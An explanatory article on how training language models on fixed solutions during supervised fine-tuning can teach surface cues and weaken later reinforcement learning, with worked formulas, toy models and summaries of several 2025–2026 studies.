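# How memorising surface cues in supervised fine-tuning can destabilise later reinforcement learning

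## What are supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and rollouts?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text from very large collections of writing. In SFT, the model learns to imitate worked solutions written by people or a stronger model. In the form of RL discussed here, the model writes its own attempts at a question, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Developers of reasoning models usually run SFT first and RL second. If the SFT solutions never vary, the model may learn to respond to a question's wording instead of its content, and it may then produce poor rollouts to learn from during RL.

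### Next-token probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token. The probability of token $y_t$, given the question $x$ and the response so far $y_{<t}$, is usually written $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training changes).

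The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular long response is very unlikely. If every token in a 1,000-token solution has probability 0.99, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.00004. Repeated attempts at one question will therefore nearly always differ somewhere, though the differences may be trivial.

Sampling temperature controls how much rollouts from the same prompt differ. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.8 or "but" with probability 0.2. Temperature 1 leaves the odds at 4 to 1, temperature 0.5 raises them to 16 to 1, and temperature 2 lowers them to 2 to 1.

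Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, entropy drops to about 0.24 bits, and nearly every draw gives the same token. A model with low entropy throughout a solution produces nearly identical rollouts.

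### One step of supervised fine-tuning

An SFT training set consists of questions paired with solution traces, meaning the written reasoning plus the final answer. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) is the negative log-probability of the given solution. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, write it in this form and average it over the training set:

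$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A training step starts with a small batch of question-solution pairs. At every position in each solution, the software gives the model the question and the solution's tokens up to that point, and reads off the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's loss. The software adds up the losses and shifts all the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. If a solution has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their losses, using natural logarithms, are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The least likely token therefore makes up about three quarters of the total.

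Pretraining uses the same loss. The main change in supervised fine-tuning, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that developers mask the question in the loss, so the model is trained to predict only the response. The model still conditions every prediction on the question $x$, so any feature of the question that helps to predict the solution can lower the loss.

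The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the given solution, so a different solution that reaches the right answer earns no credit. *TMS* (2026), which proposes a modified form of SFT, points out that partway through training, a model often favours responses that mean the same as the reference but phrase it differently. The reference then has a low probability and therefore a high loss, so the update pulls the model strongly back towards the reference's phrasing. In the paper's experiment, which fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of mathematics problems, the loss on the training solutions kept falling, while the loss on solutions outside the training set reached its minimum at step 1,000 and then rose. The rise means the model was getting worse at predicting comparable text that it had not seen.

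### One step of reinforcement learning

RL checks the model's answers instead of giving it solutions. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual check for mathematics, in which a deterministic program compares the model's answer with the known one, allowing for equivalent forms, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the program can run tests instead.

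The most common algorithm in the work on this subject is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question it samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the current model and gives each a reward $r_i$. Then it computes an advantage for each rollout, which expresses how much better or worse that rollout did than the rest of its group. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on the model that made this recipe famous, gives the formula as

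$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose three of eight rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.625 / 0.484 \approx +1.29$, and each failure gets $-0.375 / 0.484 \approx -0.77$. The training step then raises the probability of every token in the three successful rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the five failures, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a probability far in one update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

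The share of successes decides how strongly each rollout counts.

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a large positive advantage to a lone success on a hard question and a large negative advantage to a lone failure on an easy one. Lambert notes that some researchers drop the division because it favours questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. If all eight rollouts in a group succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are the same, so every advantage is zero.

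GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout. It does not distinguish sound steps from lucky ones, or reasoned solutions from memorised ones. If a memorised response passes the check, RL reinforces it like any other.

The bigger difference between SFT and RL is the source of the training text. SFT uses a fixed set of solutions, while RL uses rollouts generated by the current version of the model. RL can't reward an approach that never appears in a rollout, so the habits a model learned in SFT shape the data it trains on in RL.

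### Counting successes

Pass@k is the share of questions that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. On a ten-question test, a model that always solves the same five questions and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves each question half the time also has an expected pass@1 of 50%, but its expected pass@8 is 99.6%, because the chance of missing a question eight times in a row is 1 in 256. RL gets far more useful training signal from the second model, which solves every question some of the time.

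The measurements in *TMS* show a milder version of this contrast. SFT raised pass@1 from 48.1% to 62.4%, but pass@100 only from 62.0% to 66.0%. A model trained with GRPO had nearly the same pass@1, 63.5%, but a higher pass@100, 73.9%. SFT mostly made the model more reliable on questions that the base model (the model before either stage) could already solve if it had enough tries.

Test results also depend on which questions the test contains. A question is in-distribution if it resembles the training questions, and out-of-distribution if it differs from them in some stated way. If a model trained on word problems about train speeds, another train problem with new numbers is in-distribution. The same calculation in a story about filling a bathtub is out-of-distribution in its wording, and a train problem that needs calculus is out-of-distribution in its difficulty. How well a model handles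 one of these differences is weak evidence of how well it handles the other.

### Why SFT usually comes first

RL can start from a base model with no SFT. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way because it hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might restrict what the model explores. It sampled 16 rollouts per question at temperature 1 and rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The model's average pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Before starting RL on R1, DeepSeek therefore gave the model a "cold start" with SFT on a small set of examples ("thousands", in *DeepSeek-R1*) written in a readable, conversational style.

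One reason to use SFT is to teach a model the correct output format. *KnowGPO* (2026) trained a search agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model with about 8,100 example searches. After three epochs (passes over the data), the model wrote its tool calls in the correct form more than 98.5% of the time. Rewarding good format during RL cannot always replace this training. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a base model trained with RL had to build a database and look facts up in it. Even with a tailored prompt and format rewards, it struggled to produce valid output and answered from memory instead.

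The other reason is that RL needs some early successes to reward. If a model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight rollouts has less than an 8% chance of containing a success. If it solves the question once in ten attempts, the chance is 57%. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) describes this problem in code generation. Most programs from the base model contained syntax errors and scored near zero, so GRPO had almost no differences in score to learn from and made no progress. After SFT, the programs compiled and ran. Many still gave wrong outputs, but some passed more tests than others, which was enough for GRPO to learn from.

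Current systems keep this order and add stages. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA (2026) fine-tuned its Super model on reasoning traces from other companies' models, mostly Moonshot's Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, and discarded any trace shorter than 5,000 tokens. It then applied RL with 16 rollouts per question. On competitive programming problems, a solution received a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA then trained specialist copies of the model and merged their skills back into one model by distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on text the student generates. Reasoning performance had levelled off after one pass over an earlier teacher's traces, but it kept improving over several passes with Kimi K3's. This is relevant to memorisation because it gives developers good reason to train a model on the same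 solutions repeatedly.

SFT does not have to come before RL. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of research agents, found that about half of the papers it tabulated skipped the cold start for simplicity. The rest used it and reported steadier early training and faster learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applied SFT after RL for three of its models. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trained agents to use tools while talking to simulated users, GRPO did better from the base model than from the fine-tuned one. The paper suggests that the cold start may have narrowed exploration, but it did not test this by varying the cold start.

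Researchers don't yet know how much SFT is enough. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, RL from early SFT checkpoints (saved copies of the model) started lower than RL from later ones but ended at about the same level. If this result holds elsewhere, the model gains the two benefits of SFT early, and longer fine-tuning adds risk with little further benefit.

### The claim in three links

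The suspicion about SFT and later RL is really a chain of separate claims, and each could be true while the next is false.

1. Training on fixed solutions teaches surface cues. A surface cue is a feature of a question's wording or format that goes with the right response in the training data but does not determine it.
2. Reliance on such cues makes the model's behaviour inconsistent across variants, which are versions of a question with changed wording, names, numbers or conditions and a known correct answer.
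3. That inconsistency harms the RL stage.

*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) gives a clear example of a surface cue. It asks a model whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle and varies one of the angles. The right answer is yes only at 90 degrees. A misleading version of the question includes the phrase "right angle" even when the stated angle is different, so a model that relies on the phrase instead of checking the angle will wrongly answer yes. The paper lists this failure to check a theorem's conditions among the faults that ordinary SFT does not fix and often makes worse.

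*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared SFT and RL on a variant of a programming task that kept the task the same but rewrote the story around it. With the original story, SFT had reduced the number of failures in which the model chose the wrong kind of algorithm. With the new story, the fine-tuned model fell back almost to the base model's level, while a model trained with RL kept most of its improvement. Results like this are the basis for the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) disputes.

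Studies of the last link usually vary the amount of SFT and then measure what RL adds. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a paper on finding security flaws in code, GRPO did much worse without any SFT. But as the number of SFT epochs grew, the gain from GRPO shrank and eventually became a loss. This is consistent with the claim, but the experiment did not isolate surface cues as the cause, so some other harm from long fine-tuning could also explain the result. No known study follows one model through all three links.

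### What "unstable rollouts" can mean

The phrase covers three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A model can solve a question in one wording and miss it in another. Reliance on surface cues should produce this instability, and detecting it requires a test with several wordings of the same question.

A model can also get the same question right in some samples and wrong in others, even when the wording is fixed. *KnowGPO* selected for this variation by keeping for RL only the 649 questions on which the fine-tuned model had a pass@5 between 0.4 and 0.6. Such rollouts can fairly be called unstable, but it would be odd to call the variation a fault, because GRPO depends on it.

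Finally, success can collapse during RL, meaning that the average reward rises for a while and then falls, or never rises. This happens over a training run, so testing a single checkpoint can't show it directly. Some developers use SFT to prevent it. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* cites ARPO, a method whose developers added a cold start to avoid reward collapse early in RL.

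Memorisation can reduce the variation between rollouts on the same prompt while increasing the variation between different wordings of a problem. For example, a model that has memorised the solution to a problem about a train might succeed on all eight rollouts with the training wording, in nearly the same words each time, then fail all eight in the same way when the train is changed to a ferry. Its average success over the two wordings is 50%, the same as for an unsure model that gets four out of eight right on each. GRPO can learn from the differences in reward within each of the unsure model's groups of rollouts, but the memorising model's groups have no such differences, even though its behaviour changes sharply with the wording.

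There is some evidence for both problems. In *TMS*, the entropy of the model's answers fell from 2.45 to 0.85 after SFT on single reference solutions, which means its attempts became much more alike. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, a fine-tuned model lost its gains when the stories were reworded. But these were different models on different tasks, and neither result shows how often one checkpoint has both problems.

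## Why would training on fixed solutions teach surface cues?

The SFT loss encourages a model to use any feature of a question that helps predict the given solution, even if that feature is irrelevant to why the solution is right.

People use "memorisation" for several different outcomes of training on fixed solutions. In verbatim recall, the model reproduces a stored text, such as the exact solution to a training question. In reliance on cues, it reacts to a feature like the phrase "right angle" wherever the phrase appears, including in questions it has never seen. In knowledge of rules, it has stored something generally true, such as the Pythagorean theorem and the condition for using it. The claim about later RL concerns only reliance on cues. An experimenter can distinguish these outcomes with two tests. The first swaps a few words for synonyms, which should make verbatim recall fail.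 The second keeps the cue but changes the condition, as in the misleading triangle questions, which should make reliance on cues fail.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose that every training question about a right-angled triangle contains the phrase "right angle" and no other question does. A model could learn to use the Pythagorean theorem when the phrase appears, or to use it when one angle is 90 degrees. Both rules make the same prediction on every training question, so they have the same loss. Which one the model learns depends on which feature is easier to pick up.

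A toy logistic model shows how lopsided the result can be. It has two inputs and two weights, so it illustrates the logic and does not simulate a language model. Let $c$ be +1 if the angle is 90 degrees and −1 otherwise, and let $s$ be +1 if the phrase appears and −1 otherwise. In training the two always agree with each other and with the right label. Suppose also that the phrase enters the model at three times the strength of the angle, because a fixed phrase is easier to detect than a condition that takes some working out. The model's score for "the theorem applies" is

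$$z = w_c\,c + w_s\,(3s)$$

and the probability it gives to that answer is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both weights start at zero. If $p$ is the probability the model currently gives to the right label and $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_c = \eta\,(1-p), \qquad \Delta w_s = 3\eta\,(1-p)$$

So $w_s$ is always three times $w_c$. The phrase contributes $3w_s = 9w_c$ to the score and the angle contributes $w_c$, so the phrase makes up nine tenths of the total. The factor of three counts twice because a stronger input makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that weight.

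If training stops when $w_c = 0.5$, a training question with a right angle gets a score of 5, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%. If a new question states that the triangle's angle is 60 degrees but mentions a "right angle" elsewhere, the score is $-0.5 + 4.5 = 4$. The model still follows the phrase, with 80% of its usual margin, and gives the wrong answer a probability of 98.2%. If both inputs had entered at equal strength, they would have cancelled, and each answer would have had a probability of 50%.

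This changes if the phrase and the angle sometimes disagree in the training set and the angle is always right. The model can then fit every question only if $w_c$ is larger than $3w_s$. Gradient descent still favours the phrase at first. With 5% of questions in conflict, the first step makes $w_s$ 2.7 times as large as $w_c$. But the conflicting questions soon have the largest losses, and training on them increases $w_c$ relative to $w_s$.

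Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied the same competition in real networks. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two noisy features, made the less predictive one more available, and measured how much more each trained network relied on it than a statistically optimal classifier would. When the features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available feature even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased towards the available feature.

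Hermann and colleagues also found almost no bias in linear models, which the toy resembles. In their experiments, each feature carried some information that the other lacked, so the data determined the best weights. The toy's bias depends on its features being perfect duplicates in training, which means many weightings fit the data equally well and the model relies more on the stronger input. However, a network with even one hidden layer of nonlinear units was biased on the noisy data too. Language models are deep and nonlinear, so there is reason to expect them to favour easy features whether or not the duplication is perfect, although Hermann and colleagues tested only small networks and image classifiers.

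*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability, or how easily a network learns it, rises with its correlation with the true label. If a narrow SFT set nearly always pairs a certain wording with a certain kind of solution, that wording could therefore be both predictive and easy to learn.

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem with the ordinary training loss, which can't distinguish examples that promote inference from examples that a model can fit with keywords or templates. It uses gradients instead, flagging an example if its gradient aligns poorly with a reference direction for transferable reasoning and is concentrated on the final answer's tokens.

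### A sentence pattern as the cue

Language models do pick up such cues. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 sentences stating facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern. For example, every sentence linking a place to its country had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y".

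The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, supplied the right Y 94% of the time in the trained wording. It scored 93% with synonyms, so recall of the exact prompt can't explain its accuracy. It also scored 93% with antonyms, which reversed the meaning. Accuracy fell to 40% when Shaib and colleagues put the same pairs into a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. Simple recall of the pairs can't explain the drop, because the pairs had not changed.

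The design exaggerates the effect somewhat, because Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences that never name the relation between X and Y. The pattern was often the only sign of whether the model should supply a country, a continent or something else, so it was sensible for the model to use it.

The tests on ordinary instructions are closer to practice. On a tweet-sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% when synonyms replaced words in the task's usual instruction, and 48% when the instruction followed another task's pattern. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both cases, but its score on the antonym versions fell from 67% to 22%.

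### Parts of the prompt that never change

A prompt usually contains text besides the question, such as a description of the available tools, the rules of a game or the required format. An SFT set often repeats this text word for word in every example.

Suppose every training prompt includes the instruction "use at most three steps" and every solution has three steps. One model follows the instruction, while another writes three steps regardless of the prompt. Both can assign the same probabilities to the training solutions and so have the same loss. Their outputs differ only when the instruction changes, and the training set has no examples of that.

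We reach the same answer with the logistic model. If we add an intercept $b$ and an input $k$ that is always +1 in training, with weight $w$, the score includes $b + wk$. The data can determine only the sum $b + w$. The settings $b=2, w=0$ and $b=0, w=2$ therefore fit equally well, but if $k$ changes to −1, the first contributes +2 to the score and the second contributes −2.

This argument shows that a model can ignore constant text without increasing its training loss, but not that it will. A pretrained model may already have a habit of following instructions, and a constant instruction neither penalises nor helps preserve that habit. Experiments could test whether the habit survives, for example by giving the fine-tuned model a deliberately false description of its environment.

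### One reference solution per question

Most questions have several good solutions, but an SFT set often contains only one. The loss then counts every other valid solution as an error.

The gradient shows how strongly. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score $z_k$ for each token $k$ in its vocabulary. At a position where the reference token is $y_t$, the derivative of the loss is

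$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = \pi(k) - \mathbb{1}[k = y_t]$$

where $\pi(k)$ is the model's current probability for token $k$, and the last term is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. Training lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, and whether the token begins a valid solution makes no difference.

The reference solution to "What is 15% of 80?" might find 10% and add half of that, but multiplying 80 by 0.15 is also valid. Suppose the model gives probability 0.5 to the reference's first token, 0.4 to the first token of the multiplication, and 0.1 to a token that begins a mistake. The fine-tuning update pushes the valid alternative down four times as hard as the mistake, because the model gave it four times the probability.

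This would narrow the model's range of methods even if no cue were involved. The model can learn a cue when the choice of method varies between questions. Suppose the solution writer happened to take 10% first in questions about discounts and to multiply in questions about tax. A model can lower its loss by predicting which method the writer used, and the word "discount" predicts this very well. The link is harmless as long as both methods work. But if a later question gives the price after a 15% discount and asks for the original price, a model that starts by taking 10% of the given number goes wrong. If the training set had included both methods for every question, the word would not have helped to predict the method.

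*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies a formal setting where each question can have many correct answers and the learner sees demonstrations of only some. Earlier theory assumed that the demonstrator's way of choosing answers was simple enough to learn. The paper assumes only that the rule for which answers are correct comes from a limited class, and proves that methods which maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, as SFT does, can then fail. The percentage example suggests why this assumption is realistic, because checking whether an answer is 12 is easy, while predicting which route a particular writer took to it may be hard. The paper gives a different algorithm that learns to answer almost as well as the demonstrator. The proof treats the whole answer as a single choice, so it doesn't describe the token-by-token training of a large model.

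### The path-planning theorem

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) works out exactly what SFT learns in one simple task. The model must find a route from a start node to a target node through a network of one-way links. Each node is a token. A training example lists the start, the target, and then the nodes of one valid route, which the researchers generated by a random walk.

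The theorem assumes that the model's prediction of the next node depends only on the target and the current node. Let $N(t, j, k)$ be the number of times in the training data that node $k$ comes next when the target is $t$ and the current node is $j$. Then the model that minimises the SFT loss has

$$\pi(k \mid t, j) = \frac{N(t, j, k)}{\sum_{k'} N(t, j, k')}$$

whenever the denominator is above zero. If the pair $(t, j)$ never occurs in training, any prediction is equally good. The proof is short. Under the assumption, all examples with the same target and current node can share one term of the loss, and that term is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies.

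If eight of ten training routes to a target go left at a junction and two go right, the model goes left 80% of the time. It copies how often each move occurred with that target and junction, without learning why the move works. It also misses transitivity, the principle that if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C. Suppose the training routes include Paris to Lyon and Lyon to Marseille, but none passes through Paris on the way to Marseille. Then the loss doesn't train the model to head for Lyon when it is in Paris and the target is Marseille.

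The zero-count case also gives the closest formal support for the argument about constant prompts. If the training data never includes a changed instruction, the loss doesn't constrain how the model responds to one.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the prediction for each pair of target and current node can be completely independent of every other pair, which makes the model a lookup table. A real network uses the same parameters for all pairs, so learning about one route can change its predictions for another, for better or worse. The theorem shows that minimising the loss doesn't require learning the general rule, but not that a network will fail to learn it. The task also has no misleading cue, because every training route is valid.

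Wang and colleagues also trained a small transformer on the task, using a 100-node network and showing it about a fifth of the possible start-target pairs, with ten routes for each. Accuracy on unseen pairs steadily declined when they continued SFT on the same routes, but rose when they switched to policy gradient, the family of RL methods that includes GRPO. They prove that with a reward of 1 for a correct route and 0 otherwise, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy-gradient loss is identical to the SFT loss on the model's own correct routes. RL did better because the model kept generating new routes to learn from, so the weakness of SFT in this task lies more in the fixed data than in the loss.

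### The demonstrated-strategies theorem

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, study how SFT affects an LLM's choice of strategy on questions outside the training set. In their mathematical model, the LLM first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. The features it uses to represent a question are frozen, and training changes only the weights on those features. They assume that no two training questions have overlapping features, though a new question's features can overlap with those of several training questions.

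For a new question $x'$, let $o_i$ be its overlap with training question $i$. Each strategy $z$ gets a support score, which adds up the overlaps with the questions whose reference solution used that strategy:

$$\text{support}_{\text{SFT}}(z) = \sum_{i\,:\,z\text{ demonstrated on }i} o_i$$

According to the theorem, a model trained to convergence with SFT uses only the strategy with the highest support, or several if they tie. Cheng and colleagues derive a similar rule for RL, but the sum includes every question on which the strategy is valid, even if no reference solution used it there.

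Suppose a new question overlaps with training questions 1, 2 and 3 by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The reference solutions used algebra on question 1 and listed all the cases on questions 2 and 3. Algebra works on all three, but listing cases works only on questions 2 and 3.

| Strategy | Support after SFT | Support after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4 |
| Listing cases | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |

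After SFT, the model always lists cases, whereas after RL it always uses algebra. If the new question has infinitely many cases, the SFT model's chance of choosing a valid strategy goes to zero.

The theorem does not specify what the overlap consists of. If the frozen features mostly capture mathematical structure, SFT carries a strategy over to questions where it probably applies. If they mostly capture wording, SFT carries the strategy over to similarly worded questions, so the model relies on a surface cue. Experiments are needed to determine which is true of a given language model.

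Convergence is also much slower than the stated result suggests. In the proof, the odds favouring the better-supported strategy grow as training time raised to the power of the difference in support. The difference in the example is 0.2, so raising the odds of listing cases tenfold would take 100,000 times as much training. A real SFT run of a few epochs would shift the preference without eliminating the alternative.

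Cheng and colleagues compared the theory with two real models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They fine-tuned both on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions, which came from the larger Qwen3-32B. Gemma then got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and coding, while Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the solutions used strategies closer to those the smaller Qwen model already tended to use. That is plausible, but the experiment measured forgetting across subjects and didn't test whether either model had become more sensitive to wording.

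### Cues inside the solutions

The solution text can also contain misleading features. The model predicts each step from the question and the steps before it, so an earlier step can become a cue for a later one. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of this in mathematical reasoning. The researchers sampled solutions from a fine-tuned model and kept those with the right final answer. Some of these solutions contained wrong or irrelevant steps that did not affect the answer. A model trained on such a solution learns to predict the next valid step from text that includes these steps, and may come to treat them as a cause of what follows. Research on imitation learning calls this causal confusion.

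To test this idea, Setlur and colleagues took steps that usually led the fine-tuned model to a wrong answer and inserted them into that model's solutions, which still ended correctly. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the original fine-tuned model and often produced more of the bad steps. This result fits causal confusion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model learned to write bad steps by imitating them.

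How unfamiliar a solution is to the student model seems to matter, as well as how many solutions there are. In the same work, with one solution per question, training on the 7-billion-parameter model's own solutions beat training on solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by more than one percentage point. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the model's own solutions being easier to fit, which leaves less need for memorisation.

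### Planting more or fewer cues

If SFT readily teaches a model accidental patterns, a training set with more of them should do more damage. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such patterns in 10% or 90% of the training examples and compared SFT with two methods that learn from preferences. DPO trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and KTO trains on single responses marked good or bad. They tested 162 checkpoints, one for each combination of three Llama models, nine datasets, three methods and two levels of contamination. The table gives the accuracy at 10% and then at 90% contamination, averaged over the three models.

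| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a set word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain a set word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
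| Questions on a passage: the answer lies in the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a passage: the preferred reply is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: replies use only three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

On the two remaining instruction tasks, SFT scored zero at both levels, which leaves nothing to compare.

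Shuieh and colleagues conclude that SFT appears more susceptible to shortcuts in mathematics, but their results don't support this well. SFT scored far below the other methods in mathematics even at 10% contamination, and its scores rose when the planted pattern became more common. SFT also ran for three epochs at a higher learning rate, while the other methods ran for one.

The largest fall, from 46.5% to 10.8%, came from training on "no answer" as the preferred reply. A model that learns to give that reply is imitating its data faithfully, so this is weak evidence about surface cues. The position of the answer in the passage is a better test, because it is a superficial feature of the prompt that correlates with the right response. In that test, SFT lost about 12 points, while DPO and KTO lost about one or less. But DPO and KTO scores were already close to 30%, so they had less room to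 fall.

Most of the planted patterns were in the answers, so the study provides little evidence about cues in a question's wording. An SFT model sees only the preferred responses. It can learn to write more dates, but without rejected responses to compare them with, it can't learn that a date marks an answer as correct. The study does show that a common accidental pattern often does no measurable harm.

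Training on rollouts does not protect a model from cues either. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used RL to train agents to choose between searching the web and running code, and added a tag that suggested web search to some of the factual training questions. When the tag later appeared in maths problems, where searching is useless, the measure of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by 19.9 on the harder DeepMath. In the reverse test, adding tags that suggested code to maths training questions led to almost no extra use of code on one set of factual questions and at most a small increase on another. The cue and the right tool were equally correlated in both tests, so correlation alone did not determine whether the agents learned the cue.

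## What happens when the instructions never vary in training?

SFT does not penalise a model for ignoring an instruction that never varies, but the model may still keep its earlier tendency to follow instructions. Two studies from 2025 tested this by changing the instructions after training, and in both, fine-tuned models often behaved as they had under the original instructions. The researchers disagree about whether the cause is SFT itself or the use of prompts that never varied.

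### New rules for two games

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. One was GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. Under the rule given in the training prompts, J, Q and K all count as 10, but the test prompts changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. With 2, 3, 4 and K, for example, 3 × (10 − 4 + 2) is a solution under the training rule, and 13 + 3 + 4 × 2 is one under the test rule.

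In the other task, street navigation, the model followed written directions along a real route, choosing one action at a time. In training, it named turns by compass point, such as north or southwest. In the test, the prompt allowed only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Each task had a text version and an image version.

Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of compute for each. The slogan is therefore about SFT alone versus SFT followed by RL. RL without any SFT failed in every run on the card game, because the base model wrote long, unstructured responses that the checker could not score.

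| Test under the new rule | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved. The navigation scores are per-step accuracy, the share of single actions that match an expert's.

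Random guessing among the allowed actions would score higher than 1.3%, so worse navigation alone can't explain the fall from 80.8%. One published failure suggests that the model was still answering with compass points. The directions began "First, turn right to face northwest", and the model answered "northwest", although the prompt allowed only relative directions and the correct word was in the same sentence. The published routes all start with a turn, and a run ends after two failed attempts. A model that keeps answering with compass points would therefore rarely reach the forward moves, which have the same name under both rules. This probably explains how the score could drop almost to zero.

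The card results are harder to interpret because the test changed both the rule and the numbers. The test always included a face card, so the model had to calculate with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. A model could follow the new rule perfectly and still get the arithmetic wrong. RL's gain was also small, at 3.5 percentage points, and it depended on a checker that flagged wrong answers and let the model try again. In a separate comparison, RL improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten checking steps, but by only 0.48 points with one.

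*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the advantage of RL on both tasks, but also found that an earlier SFT checkpoint beat the RL model, so the size of the gap depends on when SFT stops.

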